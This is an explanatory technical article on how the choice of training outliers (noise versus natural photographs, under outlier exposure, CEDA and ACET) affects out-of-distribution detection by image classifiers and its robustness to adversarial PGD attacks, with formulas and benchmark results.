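# How the choice of outlier training data affects the adversarial robustness of classifiers trained to report low confidence

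## Why are classifiers trained on outliers, and why does the choice of outliers matter?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, returns one of those ten classes even when given a house number, a patch of fabric or pure static. Researchers call the kind of picture it should label in-distribution data, and any input that belongs to none of its classes out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of identifying such inputs, usually from the confidence that the classifier already reports with each answer.

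Ordinary training does little to control confidence on OOD inputs, because every training picture belongs to some class. In 2018 two research groups independently addressed this by adding pictures that belong to no class, called training outliers, and training the network to report low confidence on them. The outliers can be noise, natural photographs, generated images or deliberately perturbed images. The choice affects which unfamiliar inputs the classifier later gives low confidence, and whether its confidence stays low when an attacker alters the input to raise it. Most of the direct evidence on how the choice affects robustness to such attacks dates from 2018 to 2022.

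### Confidence as a detector

The last layer of a network with K classes produces K scores, f₁ to f_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It cannot fall below 1/K, so a ten-class network that scores every class equally has a confidence of 0.1. Because the exponential grows fast, modest differences between scores produce lopsided probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

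This makes confidence a poor estimate of probability but a surprisingly decent way to rank inputs, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Their classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a mean confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise. Most real digits scored even higher, so a detector that ranked inputs by confidence alone did far better than chance.

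Such a detector accepts an input if its confidence reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Two measures of detector quality are common in the literature. The AUC is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

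Suppose a classifier gives four CIFAR-10 photographs confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four house numbers confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Of the sixteen possible pairs of a photograph and a house number, the photograph has the higher confidence in twelve and ties in one, so the AUC is 12.5/16, or 0.78. Accepting 95% of only four photographs means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.60 and two of the four house numbers are also accepted, which gives an FPR of 50%. If an attacker raises the confidence for all four house numbers to 1.00, the AUC falls to 0 and the FPR rises to 100%. An AUC computed after such an attack is called an adversarial AUC, and it is often far below chance.

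Publications differ in which class they treat as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the OOD inputs, so its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the eight confidences above, before the attack, this rate is 75%, compared with 50% under the other convention. The AUC is the same under both.

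### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from their data

Part of the problem comes from the architecture. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) to the output of each hidden unit, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. This splits the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same units are set to zero, so every class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

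Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018, usually cited by its 2019 conference date) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network highly confident. Specifically, if no region of the network gives two classes identical linear coefficients, then for almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows.

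In the proof, increasing α moves αx outwards along a ray from the origin. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point the ray stays in one region. In that region the score of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k is the slope of that class's score along the ray. The gap between the score of the class with the largest slope and every other score grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

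Suppose there are two classes, whose scores in the final region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. The gap between them is 0.2α − 1. At α = 5 the gap is zero and the confidence is 0.5, the lowest possible value. The confidence rises to 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 30, and 0.99998 at α = 60, even though the input has only become larger, not more like the first class. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature" before the softmax is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the network still becomes highly confident at a larger α. With a temperature of 10, it reaches 0.993 at α = 255 instead of 30.

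Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training examples, because its scores fade towards zero with distance. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem's proof is about ReLU and does not extend automatically to smooth activations such as GELU. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the GELU network they measured diverged on both sides. The MNIST classifier that gave noise 91% confidence was also a GELU network, so overconfidence does not require the theorem's exact conditions.

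The theorem has a more serious gap for images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.5 can at most double. The final region of a ray may lie entirely outside the box of valid images, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to any image the classifier could receive. It therefore gives only a reason to suspect overconfidence on valid images, which experiments have to confirm. Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until normally trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, which in most cases took the images out of the valid range. But when they projected the scaled images back into that range, at least 98.7% still got confidence above 95% on every dataset. Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network gave house-number photographs a mean confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for its own test images.

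The theorem also applies to ReLU networks trained on outliers. As long as the condition on the coefficients holds, their confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. But training can lower confidence inside the box of valid images, which is where low confidence matters in practice.

### Two losses for the same goal

The methods of 2018 share one training objective. It adds a term for outliers to the usual classification loss:

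average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images x with label y + λ · average of L_out(z) over outliers z

The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Outlier exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output:

L_out(z) = −(1/K) · (log p₁(z) + … + log p_K(z))

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), from Hein and colleagues, penalises the logarithm of the confidence itself:

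L_out(z) = max over k of log p_k(z)

For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and a very large set of natural photographs as outliers. Hein and colleagues used λ = 1 and noise images. Both losses reach their minimum when all K probabilities equal 1/K, and the literature often treats them as interchangeable. They are not quite, as three possible outputs of a ten-class network on an outlier show:

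| Output on an outlier | Confidence | OE loss | CEDA loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes at 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| One class at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 0.91 | 4.15 | −0.09 |
| Nine classes at 0.11, one at 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.11 | 4.28 | −2.20 |

The last output has almost the lowest confidence possible, and CEDA barely penalises it. OE penalises it more than the confident output above it, because one class probability is close to zero. When the network is almost certain of a class, the gradient of the CEDA loss with respect to the scores shrinks towards zero, while that of the OE loss does not, so CEDA corrects the worst mistakes only weakly at first. When two experiments differ in both outliers and loss, as the original OE and CEDA experiments do, the loss may explain some of the difference in their results.

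New methods still start from this recipe. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-term objective but replaces the outlier term with one that acts on the network's internal features. *AOE* (2026) criticises the uniform target, arguing that pushing every outlier towards equal probabilities squeezes the margins between classes and so limits how far the network can separate outliers from in-distribution inputs. It instead trains towards a softened version of the network's own predictions on each outlier. This helps less when the outliers have little to do with the classes, because the softened predictions are then nearly uniform anyway.

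### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually small, computed to alter the network's output. Researchers define "small" by fixing a set of permitted images around a starting image, called the seed. This set is usually the l∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the seed's by at most ε.

Tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose that near the seed the gap between two class scores is linear, with a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, on each value. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in the direction that raises the gap, the gap rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. With shifts of 0.3 it rises by 9.2, enough to take a two-class network's confidence from 0.5 to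 0.9999.

Real networks are linear only in patches, so the attacker proceeds in steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard method, works like this:

1. Start at the seed, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the attacker's target.
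3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2, and often run the whole search again from other starting points.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). If a pixel starts at 0.50 and PGD keeps moving it up in steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.03, it goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and then stays there. The usual attack on a classifier increases the loss on the correct label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input has no correct label, so the attacker instead raises the classifier's confidence in whichever class is easiest.

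A successful run of PGD proves that a permitted image with high confidence exists for that seed, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that none exists. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that better solutions are hard to find with gradients, but it does not rule out isolated peaks. They also used ordinary labelled images, so the finding may not hold for attacks on the confidence of noise or unfamiliar photographs.

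Adversarial training runs such a search during training, so the network learns from the perturbed inputs. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) runs the search around each training outlier.

### How the outliers set the ideal answer

It is possible to work out exactly what confidence a perfect learner would report, and the answer depends on the outliers. The OE loss on an outlier equals the average classification loss one would get by giving that outlier a class label at random. Training with OE is thus ordinary classification on a mixed stream: some inputs come from the in-distribution data with true labels, the rest are outliers with random ones. The best possible prediction for an input x is the share of each label among inputs like x in that stream:

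p(y|x) = p(in|x) · p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) · 1/K

Here p(in|x) is the probability that x came from the in-distribution part. Meinke and Hein built a classifier around this mixture in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (2019). Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that this mixture is the exact optimum of the OE loss.

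The ideal confidence at an input x depends on r = p(x|in)/p(x|out), the ratio of the in-distribution density to the outlier density. If there are ten classes, the two sources have equal prior probability, and the label of x would be certain if x were in-distribution, then the ideal confidence is (r + 0.1)/(r + 1). This is about 0.11 where outliers are a hundred times denser than in-distribution images (r = 0.01), 0.55 where the two are equally dense, and 0.91 where in-distribution images are nine times denser.

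The weight λ acts as the prior odds of an outlier, so equal priors correspond to λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, as in the original OE experiments, the confidence at r = 1 would be 0.70 instead of 0.55. Under the CEDA loss, when the label is certain and λ = 1, the optimal confidence is 0.1 wherever r is below 1 and 1 wherever r is above 1, so it jumps at r = 1 instead of rising gradually as it does under the OE loss.

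Changing the set of outliers changes p(x|out), and therefore r, at every point of the input space. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might be shown a picture of a house number. If the outliers are a broad collection of photographs, pictures like this are far more common among them than among the CIFAR-10 images, so r is small and low confidence is correct. If the outliers are all noise, the formula may not yield low confidence for the same picture.

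Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with OpenImages photographs as outliers and measured the FPR at 95% TPR. Compared with normal training, OE lowered the FPR from 64% to 3% on held-out OpenImages photographs and from 48% to 10% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, such as pickup trucks, it lowered the FPR only from 60% to 54%. The outliers helped most with inputs like themselves, substantially with some quite different inputs, and little with inputs that resemble the in-distribution data.

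Nobody has a sample of the OOD inputs that a classifier will receive in use, so the training outliers are always a substitute. OE therefore uses a large and varied set. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that this is not always possible, because a factory, for example, can record any amount of normal machine operation but has few recordings of the defects it wants to detect. *GAFD-CC* (2025) objects to training on outliers mainly because unrepresentative ones bias a detector towards the kinds of OOD input in its training data.

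Some inputs resemble neither the in-distribution data nor the training outliers. Where both densities are zero, p(in|x) is zero divided by zero, so the training data do not determine its value. The network still reports some confidence there, which depends on its architecture and on chance details of training.

Uniform noise has the same positive density at every valid image, which makes the ratio well defined everywhere, but a network learns only from samples. The chance that a uniform noise image lands within 0.3 of a given CIFAR-sized photograph in all 3,072 values is at most 0.6 to the power 3,072, which is below 10⁻⁶⁸⁰, so no training run will draw one. A network can therefore report 0.1 confidence on every noise image it has seen and still report any confidence around photographs. The neighbourhood of each noise image, where a PGD attack searches, is almost as empty of other samples.

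## What does training on noise achieve?

Noise is about the least specific outlier one can pick. Hein and colleagues, who used it for both CEDA and ACET, call their approach agnostic because it does not require guessing which unfamiliar images a classifier will be given later. They also used one set of parameters for all their tests and kept every test collection of OOD images out of training, whereas some earlier work had tuned its detector separately for each collection or had trained on one of them.

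Their other reason is that noise almost never shows a real class. If an outlier is a picture of a frog, the outlier term pushes the network towards uncertainty about frogs while the classification term pushes it towards certainty. This conflict is more likely if an attack alters the outlier first, because the attack moves towards images that make the network confident, and a real frog is such an image. Uniform noise is practically never near a photograph, so an attack that starts from noise is very unlikely to reach a frog. Hein and colleagues could therefore let their attack shift every pixel value by up to 0.3, enough to turn a mid-grey 0.5 into a dark 0.2 or a bright 0.8, with little risk of producing a real class.

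### The noise recipe

The recipe for one batch of noise images has three steps:

1. For half of the images, take a training picture and put its pixels in random order. For the other half, draw every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Blur each image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is between 1.0 and 2.5.
3. Stretch the contrast so that the values run from 0 to 1 again.

Shuffling the pixels of a ship photograph keeps its blues and greys but makes the ship unrecognisable. Blurring gives the noise more of the coarse structure that photographs have. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike in a photograph but are unrelated in raw noise, so a network could probably tell the two apart by that difference alone and learn little else. Blurring also averages away most of the contrast. For uniform noise, the standard deviation of the pixel values falls from 0.29 to about 0.08 with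 the narrowest filter and 0.03 with the widest, which is close to plain grey. The third step restores the contrast.

The result looks like soft blotches. It isn't specific to any kind of object, but it is specific in texture, since blurred noise fills only a small part of the space that raw static could in principle cover. Hein and colleagues report no experiment that separates the ingredients, so their results don't show how much the blur or the shuffled photographs contribute.

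### From CEDA to ACET

CEDA adds as many fresh noise images to each batch as there are labelled images. Hein and colleagues worried that this might take far too many samples, because each one says something only about its own small surroundings. ACET spends more computation on each sample instead. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and draw an equal number of noise seeds.
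2. From each seed, run 40 PGD steps that raise the network's confidence in whichever class is easiest, without leaving the l∞ ball of radius 0.3 around the seed.
3. Compute the CEDA loss on the resulting adversarial noise instead of on the seeds.
4. Add the classification loss on the labelled images and update the network's weights.

The next step starts from new seeds and attacks the updated network, so the search keeps turning up whatever weaknesses remain. In symbols, the outlier loss for a seed z is

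L_out(z) = max over u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of (max over k of log p_k(u))

PGD only approximates the outer maximum. With a radius of zero, the formula is the CEDA loss again.

ACET constrains the network much more than CEDA does, because it has to make the network nearly flat around noise. A two-class network that is linear around a CIFAR-sized seed and gives the seed a confidence of 0.5 meets CEDA's objective there, however steeply the scores change nearby. Keeping the confidence below 0.6 in the whole ball requires the gap between the two scores to stay below 0.405, so the weights on the 3,072 pixel values can average at most 0.405/(3,072 × 0.3), or 0.00044, in absolute size. A weight of 0.01 per value is more than twenty times too large and would let an attacker reach a confidence of 0.9999.

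The price is about forty extra gradient computations for every noise image, which puts ACET roughly level with ordinary adversarial training.

Each PGD step in training moves a pixel value by 0.0075, so 40 steps in the same direction take it exactly from the seed to the edge of the ball. Hein and colleagues tested with a clearly stronger attack, which took 200 steps of the same size and so could change direction and search elsewhere. But this attack starts from noise generated the same way, searches the same radius and raises the same quantity, so a good result means that the network withstands a more thorough version of the attack it trained against.

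### Results on noise and on photographs

The table shows the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, from results Hein and colleagues published in 2019. They used the classroom images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They also used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without the classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

| Input | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
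|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

On unmodified noise, a ten-class network trained with CEDA reports the lowest confidence possible, but attacking the noise removes almost all of this benefit. The adversarial AUC is 0.032 for CEDA and 0.035 for normal training, so both networks are more confident on attacked noise than on nearly all real photographs. ACET raises the adversarial AUC to 0.999. Neither method reduces accuracy here, with a test error of 8.87% for both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

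Although ACET's mean confidence on adversarial noise is only 0.112, a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 0.8% of the attacked noise images. For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues observed that the attack on a given seed either reached full confidence or made no progress. The attacks that made no progress may have had no gradient to follow.

On photographs, the benefit depends on the dataset. CEDA cuts the confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.327 and raises the AUC from 0.850 to 0.978, and ACET adds little to that. On CIFAR-100, neither method noticeably changes the confidence, and the AUC falls slightly, from 0.856 to 0.850 with CEDA and 0.852 with ACET. Hein and colleagues attribute the difficulty to similar image structure. This fits the results better than the overlap between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes, because confidence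 also barely changed on photographs of classrooms, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes, and on the reduced ImageNet, which has no similar classes left.

The results for the house-number classifier support this. Its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.732 after normal training, 0.551 after CEDA and 0.435 after ACET. On the classrooms, its confidence fell from 0.722 to 0.364 and then to 0.148, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier did not improve. So how hard the classrooms are depends on what the classifier was trained to recognize. They are much more like the photographs in CIFAR-10 than like close-ups of digits. Training on noise helps with inputs that are unlike the in-distribution data, but does almost nothing when a photograph classifier is given other photographs.

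The attack during training can also help on ordinary inputs. For the house-number classifier, switching from CEDA to ACET raised the AUC from 0.984 to 0.997 on the classrooms and from 0.960 to 0.973 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier did not improve in this way on other photographs. ACET can also use natural images as seeds instead of noise.

### The MNIST exception

On handwritten digits, CEDA alone was enough to keep confidence low on adversarial noise. Its mean confidence was 0.102, against 1.000 for normal training and 0.162 for ACET. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real digits, the CEDA network accepted 0.2% of the attacked noise images and the ACET network accepted 4.2%.

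Hein and colleagues do not explain this. A plausible reason is that MNIST digits are white strokes on a large black background. An attack that moves each value by at most 0.3 cannot turn a grey image black, so a network that has learned to look for the black background is hard to fool with an attack that starts from a grey image. It is less clear why ACET does slightly worse than CEDA. Hein and colleagues give one value per method with no spread over repeated runs, so the gap between 0.102 and 0.162 could be an accident of training, though the gap between 0.102 and 1.000 surely isn't. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by contrast, the attack brought CEDA's mean confidence on noise back up to between 0.946 and 0.985, so anyone who tested only on MNIST would badly overrate CEDA.

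CEDA and ACET also lowered mean confidence on unmodified images. For greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 0.492 with normal training to 0.105 with CEDA and 0.101 with ACET, though individual photographs still received up to 40% from the ACET network, compared with up to 99.6% from the normally trained one. For pictures of clothing, mean confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.373 with CEDA and 0.239 with ACET. For handwritten letters, it fell only from 0.821 to 0.787 and 0.752, but low confidence would not always be correct for these images, because an "o" can look exactly like a zero and an "i" exactly like a one.

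### Scaling the noise instead of attacking it

All the noise tests so far use noise generated much like the training noise. The scaling experiment, which Hein and colleagues also ran on their ACET networks, instead starts from unblurred uniform noise. The table again gives the scaling factor that produces 99.9% confidence, and a network counts as overconfident on an image if its confidence is above 95% after the image is clipped to valid pixel values.

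| Training data | Median factor, normal | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, normal | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

As the theorem implies, the ACET networks all become confident eventually, though on MNIST only at an extremely large distance. CIFAR-100 shows most clearly that ACET changed the behaviour inside the box of valid images. The median factor is still 9.9, so the network is as overconfident as before when far outside the valid range, but none of the clipped images gets a high confidence any more.

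On SVHN, training on noise had only a partial effect. The resulting network scored best under the PGD attack, with a mean confidence of 0.101 on adversarial noise and an adversarial AUC that rounds to 1.000. However, half of the rescaled noise images still fool it, and they can be made by searching over a single number, without gradients.

The clipped images explain a good deal of this. Multiplying by 50 pushes every value above 0.02 past 1, so clipping sets 98% of the values to exactly 1 and leaves an almost white picture with a few darker specks. A noise seed can lie within 0.3 of such a picture only if nearly all of its values are above 0.7, which practically never happens because the recipe stretches the noise's contrast over the full range. ACET therefore never searched near such pictures. The CIFAR-10 network was tested on nearly the same white pictures, at a median factor of 45.3,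 and was overconfident on only 3.4% of them. Its training outliers also contained practically no such pictures, so the difference was probably in part luck.

### Later work on noise and procedural images

As early as 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tried photographs distorted with noise as outliers for OE, but abandoned them because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. This seems to conflict with the large gain on house numbers under CEDA, but the two groups used different noise and different tests. A network that had only memorised the noise would behave much as the CIFAR-10 classifier did on other photographs.

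In the most prominent recent work, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) train a network first on unblurred Gaussian noise with random labels, drawing new noise and labels at every step, and only then on real photographs. With cross-entropy loss, random labels give the OE loss on average, so the first stage amounts to outlier exposure on noise. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*.

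Their starting point is that a randomly initialised network is already overconfident. The warm-up brings its confidence close to chance on noise, and on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers it has never seen. So training on noise can lower confidence on photographs, as long as the network has not yet learned to be confident about any photograph. Some of the effect remains after the network is trained on CIFAR-10. Networks with a warm-up were then less confident on house numbers than networks without one, and better at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

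House numbers are the easy case, though. They are the only photographic test where noise had already helped a CIFAR-10 classifier in 2019, and the main OOD experiment of 2024 includes no harder photographs. The networks were also small, with two to six fully connected layers of 256 units, and were trained on at most 32,000 photographs. In the press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, the researchers' university, KAIST, expects the method to apply to the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. The 2024 experiments are weak evidence for that. They also measure confidence on unaltered images, so they don't show whether a warm-up helps against an attacker.

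*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) tests noise as an outlier more directly, by varying how much of a training picture survives. Its outliers are training images with between 5% and 100% of their pixels shuffled. The fully shuffled images resemble half of the outliers in the 2019 recipe before blurring. The amount of shuffling hardly mattered for a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose average AUC was 0.980 with 5% of the pixels shuffled, 0.983 with 20% and 0.978 with all of them.

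The amount of shuffling mattered a great deal on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the classifier must tell water birds from land birds and the background usually indicates the answer. The OOD inputs were pictures with the same kinds of background that showed something else. The AUC fell from 0.965 with 5% of the pixels shuffled to 0.893 with all of them shuffled. Regmi attributes this to heavy shuffling destroying the background too, which makes the outliers trivial. A network can learn to give them low confidence without learning that a watery background alone is not evidence of a water bird. Adding noise to the pictures had a similar effect on a CIFAR-100 classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.883 with the weakest noise to 0.814 with the strongest. Regmi's figures are comparable with one another but not with those of 2019, because his training also standardises the network's internal features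 and his detector ranks inputs by more than confidence alone. Like the 2019 figures, his come from unaltered images.

Computer-generated patterns with more structure than noise are an obvious next step, but most work on them has had other aims. *FractalAD* (2023) uses fractals to train a system that finds defects in industrial products. It cuts a patch from a picture of a flawless product, changes the colours and orientation, trims the patch to an outline generated by a fractal formula and pastes it back as an artificial defect. The method does not train a classifier to lower its confidence, so its results provide little evidence on whether fractals would make better outliers than blurred noise.

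## What changes when natural images replace noise?

Training on noise barely changed a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on most other photographs. Outlier exposure (OE) instead uses photographs as the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to show that real, varied images are enough, although researchers had assumed that outliers must be synthetic or carefully chosen to lie close to the in-distribution data. A network trained to tell its own classes from many other kinds of image learns cues for doing so, and some of those cues also work on kinds it has never seen.

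Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein argue more boldly in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that the outliers should cover basically any image the classifier could receive, so the set of all natural images is a good choice. Since nobody has that set, both groups used 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in. It is a collection of 32 × 32 photographs gathered from the web for the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database.

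Outlier exposure (OE) can be added to a trained network with little extra computation. Hendrycks and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them for ten more epochs with outliers mixed in. They used only around 1% of Tiny Images, and a fixed subset of 50,000 images worked almost as well. Test error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but lowered the error to 4.26%.

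### Photographs compared with noise

The OE paper reports that noise failed as outlier data when the in-distribution data was complex, but it gives no figures. This doesn't rule out noise for simple data such as handwritten digits, where CEDA did well with it.

Two CEDA experiments allow a closer comparison because they use the same loss and test. In the 2019 results, which used noise as outliers, the AUC of a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.856 to 0.850. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used Tiny Images as outliers, it rose from 0.843 to 0.918. The networks and data augmentation also differed, but the outliers are the most likely reason for a gap this large.

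OE achieves similar results on these photographs, where training on noise had barely helped. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, switching a CIFAR-10 classifier from normal training to OE raised the AUC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 from 0.873 to 0.953. The AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.947 on the reduced ImageNet and from 0.919 to 0.986 on the LSUN classrooms.

Training with photographs as outliers can also help a classifier detect noise, even though training with noise does not help it detect photographs. In one test in the OE paper, each value in an image was set at random to one of two extremes. OE raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUC on these images from 0.799 to 0.998, without any such image in training. But for a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels), with other ImageNet photographs as outliers, the AUC on the same kind of noise rose only from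 0.620 to 0.651.

The gains are also very small when the OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes. A CIFAR-100 classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 0.754 before OE and 0.757 after it. For a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene and tested on 69 other kinds, the AUC rose from 0.615 to 0.631.

Variety among the outliers seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues used some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUC, depends on how rare the OOD inputs are. The area was 0.592 after normal training, 0.785 with ten outlier classes, 0.851 with thirty and 0.853 with fifty, compared with 0.905 for Tiny Images. They also tried images from a generative network trained alongside the classifier. Those images raised the average AUC from 0.881 to 0.896,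 and fine-tuning the same classifier on Tiny Images then raised it to 0.972.

### What the photographs contain

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, so both groups removed the CIFAR images from the outliers to keep test images out of training. But the remaining outliers came from the same web searches as the CIFAR-100 test images and were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in the same way. CIFAR-100 is therefore a favourable test for a classifier trained with Tiny Images.

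The common origin of CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images may have a second benefit, because it leaves fewer superficial cues for telling the two datasets apart. If the outliers come from a different source than the in-distribution data, a network can separate the two by traces of how each was collected and resized, and learn little about what the pictures show. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure, in which the network fits low-level differences between datasets and then does badly on inputs from a new source. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar with text. Detection improved significantly when they removed easy cues by processing the outlier sentences to look more like the in-distribution ones.

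In the 2022 experiment with OpenImages outliers, outlier exposure (OE) helped greatly on held-out OpenImages photographs but little on CIFAR-100. This would happen if the network had partly learned to recognise OpenImages by its look. Much of the well-known gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably specific to using Tiny Images as the outliers.

Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images still leaves many other photographs of the same subjects, such as dogs, ships and trucks, and the OE loss pushes the network towards uncertainty on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such pictures in their filtered set. Peng and colleagues consider this normal for outliers collected from the web, because cleaning them by hand is expensive.

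The mixture formula gives an estimate of the damage. Suppose that 5% of the outliers are indistinguishable from CIFAR-10 photographs and the rest are nothing like them. Then the density ratio r is 1/0.05, or 20, around every CIFAR-10 photograph, and the ideal confidence there is 20.1/21, or 0.957, instead of 1. This damage is mild, since nearly all other photographs still get much lower confidence. The conflict becomes more serious when the classifier is trained to have low confidence throughout a ball around each outlier, as in certified training.

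### The same classifiers under attack

Hendrycks and colleagues measured OE on images without adversarial changes, while Bitterwolf and colleagues tested it under attack. They took 1,000 images from each test set and ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, for 500 steps from each of five starting points. They also tried attacks transferred from other networks and counted the most successful result for each image. For CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, which is hardly visible.

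The table gives the AUC before and after the attack. CEDA here uses the same photographs as OE instead of noise, so the two methods differ only in their loss.

| Classifier and radius | OOD inputs | Normal training | CEDA | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.843 → 0.130 | 0.918 → 0.319 | 0.924 → 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | House numbers | 0.877 → 0.106 | 0.979 → 0.257 | 0.976 → 0.037 |
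| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 0.889 → 0.136 | 0.989 → 0.539 | 0.989 → 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 0.908 → 0.564 | 0.973 → 0.705 | 0.987 → 0.757 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 0.949 → 0.113 | 0.999 → 0.639 | 1.000 → 0.602 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | 0.957 → 0.141 | 0.999 → 0.807 | 1.000 → 0.773 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing | 0.980 → 0.342 | 0.999 → 0.821 | 0.999 → 0.768 |
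| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.880 → 0.314 | 0.926 → 0.528 | 0.927 → 0.509 |

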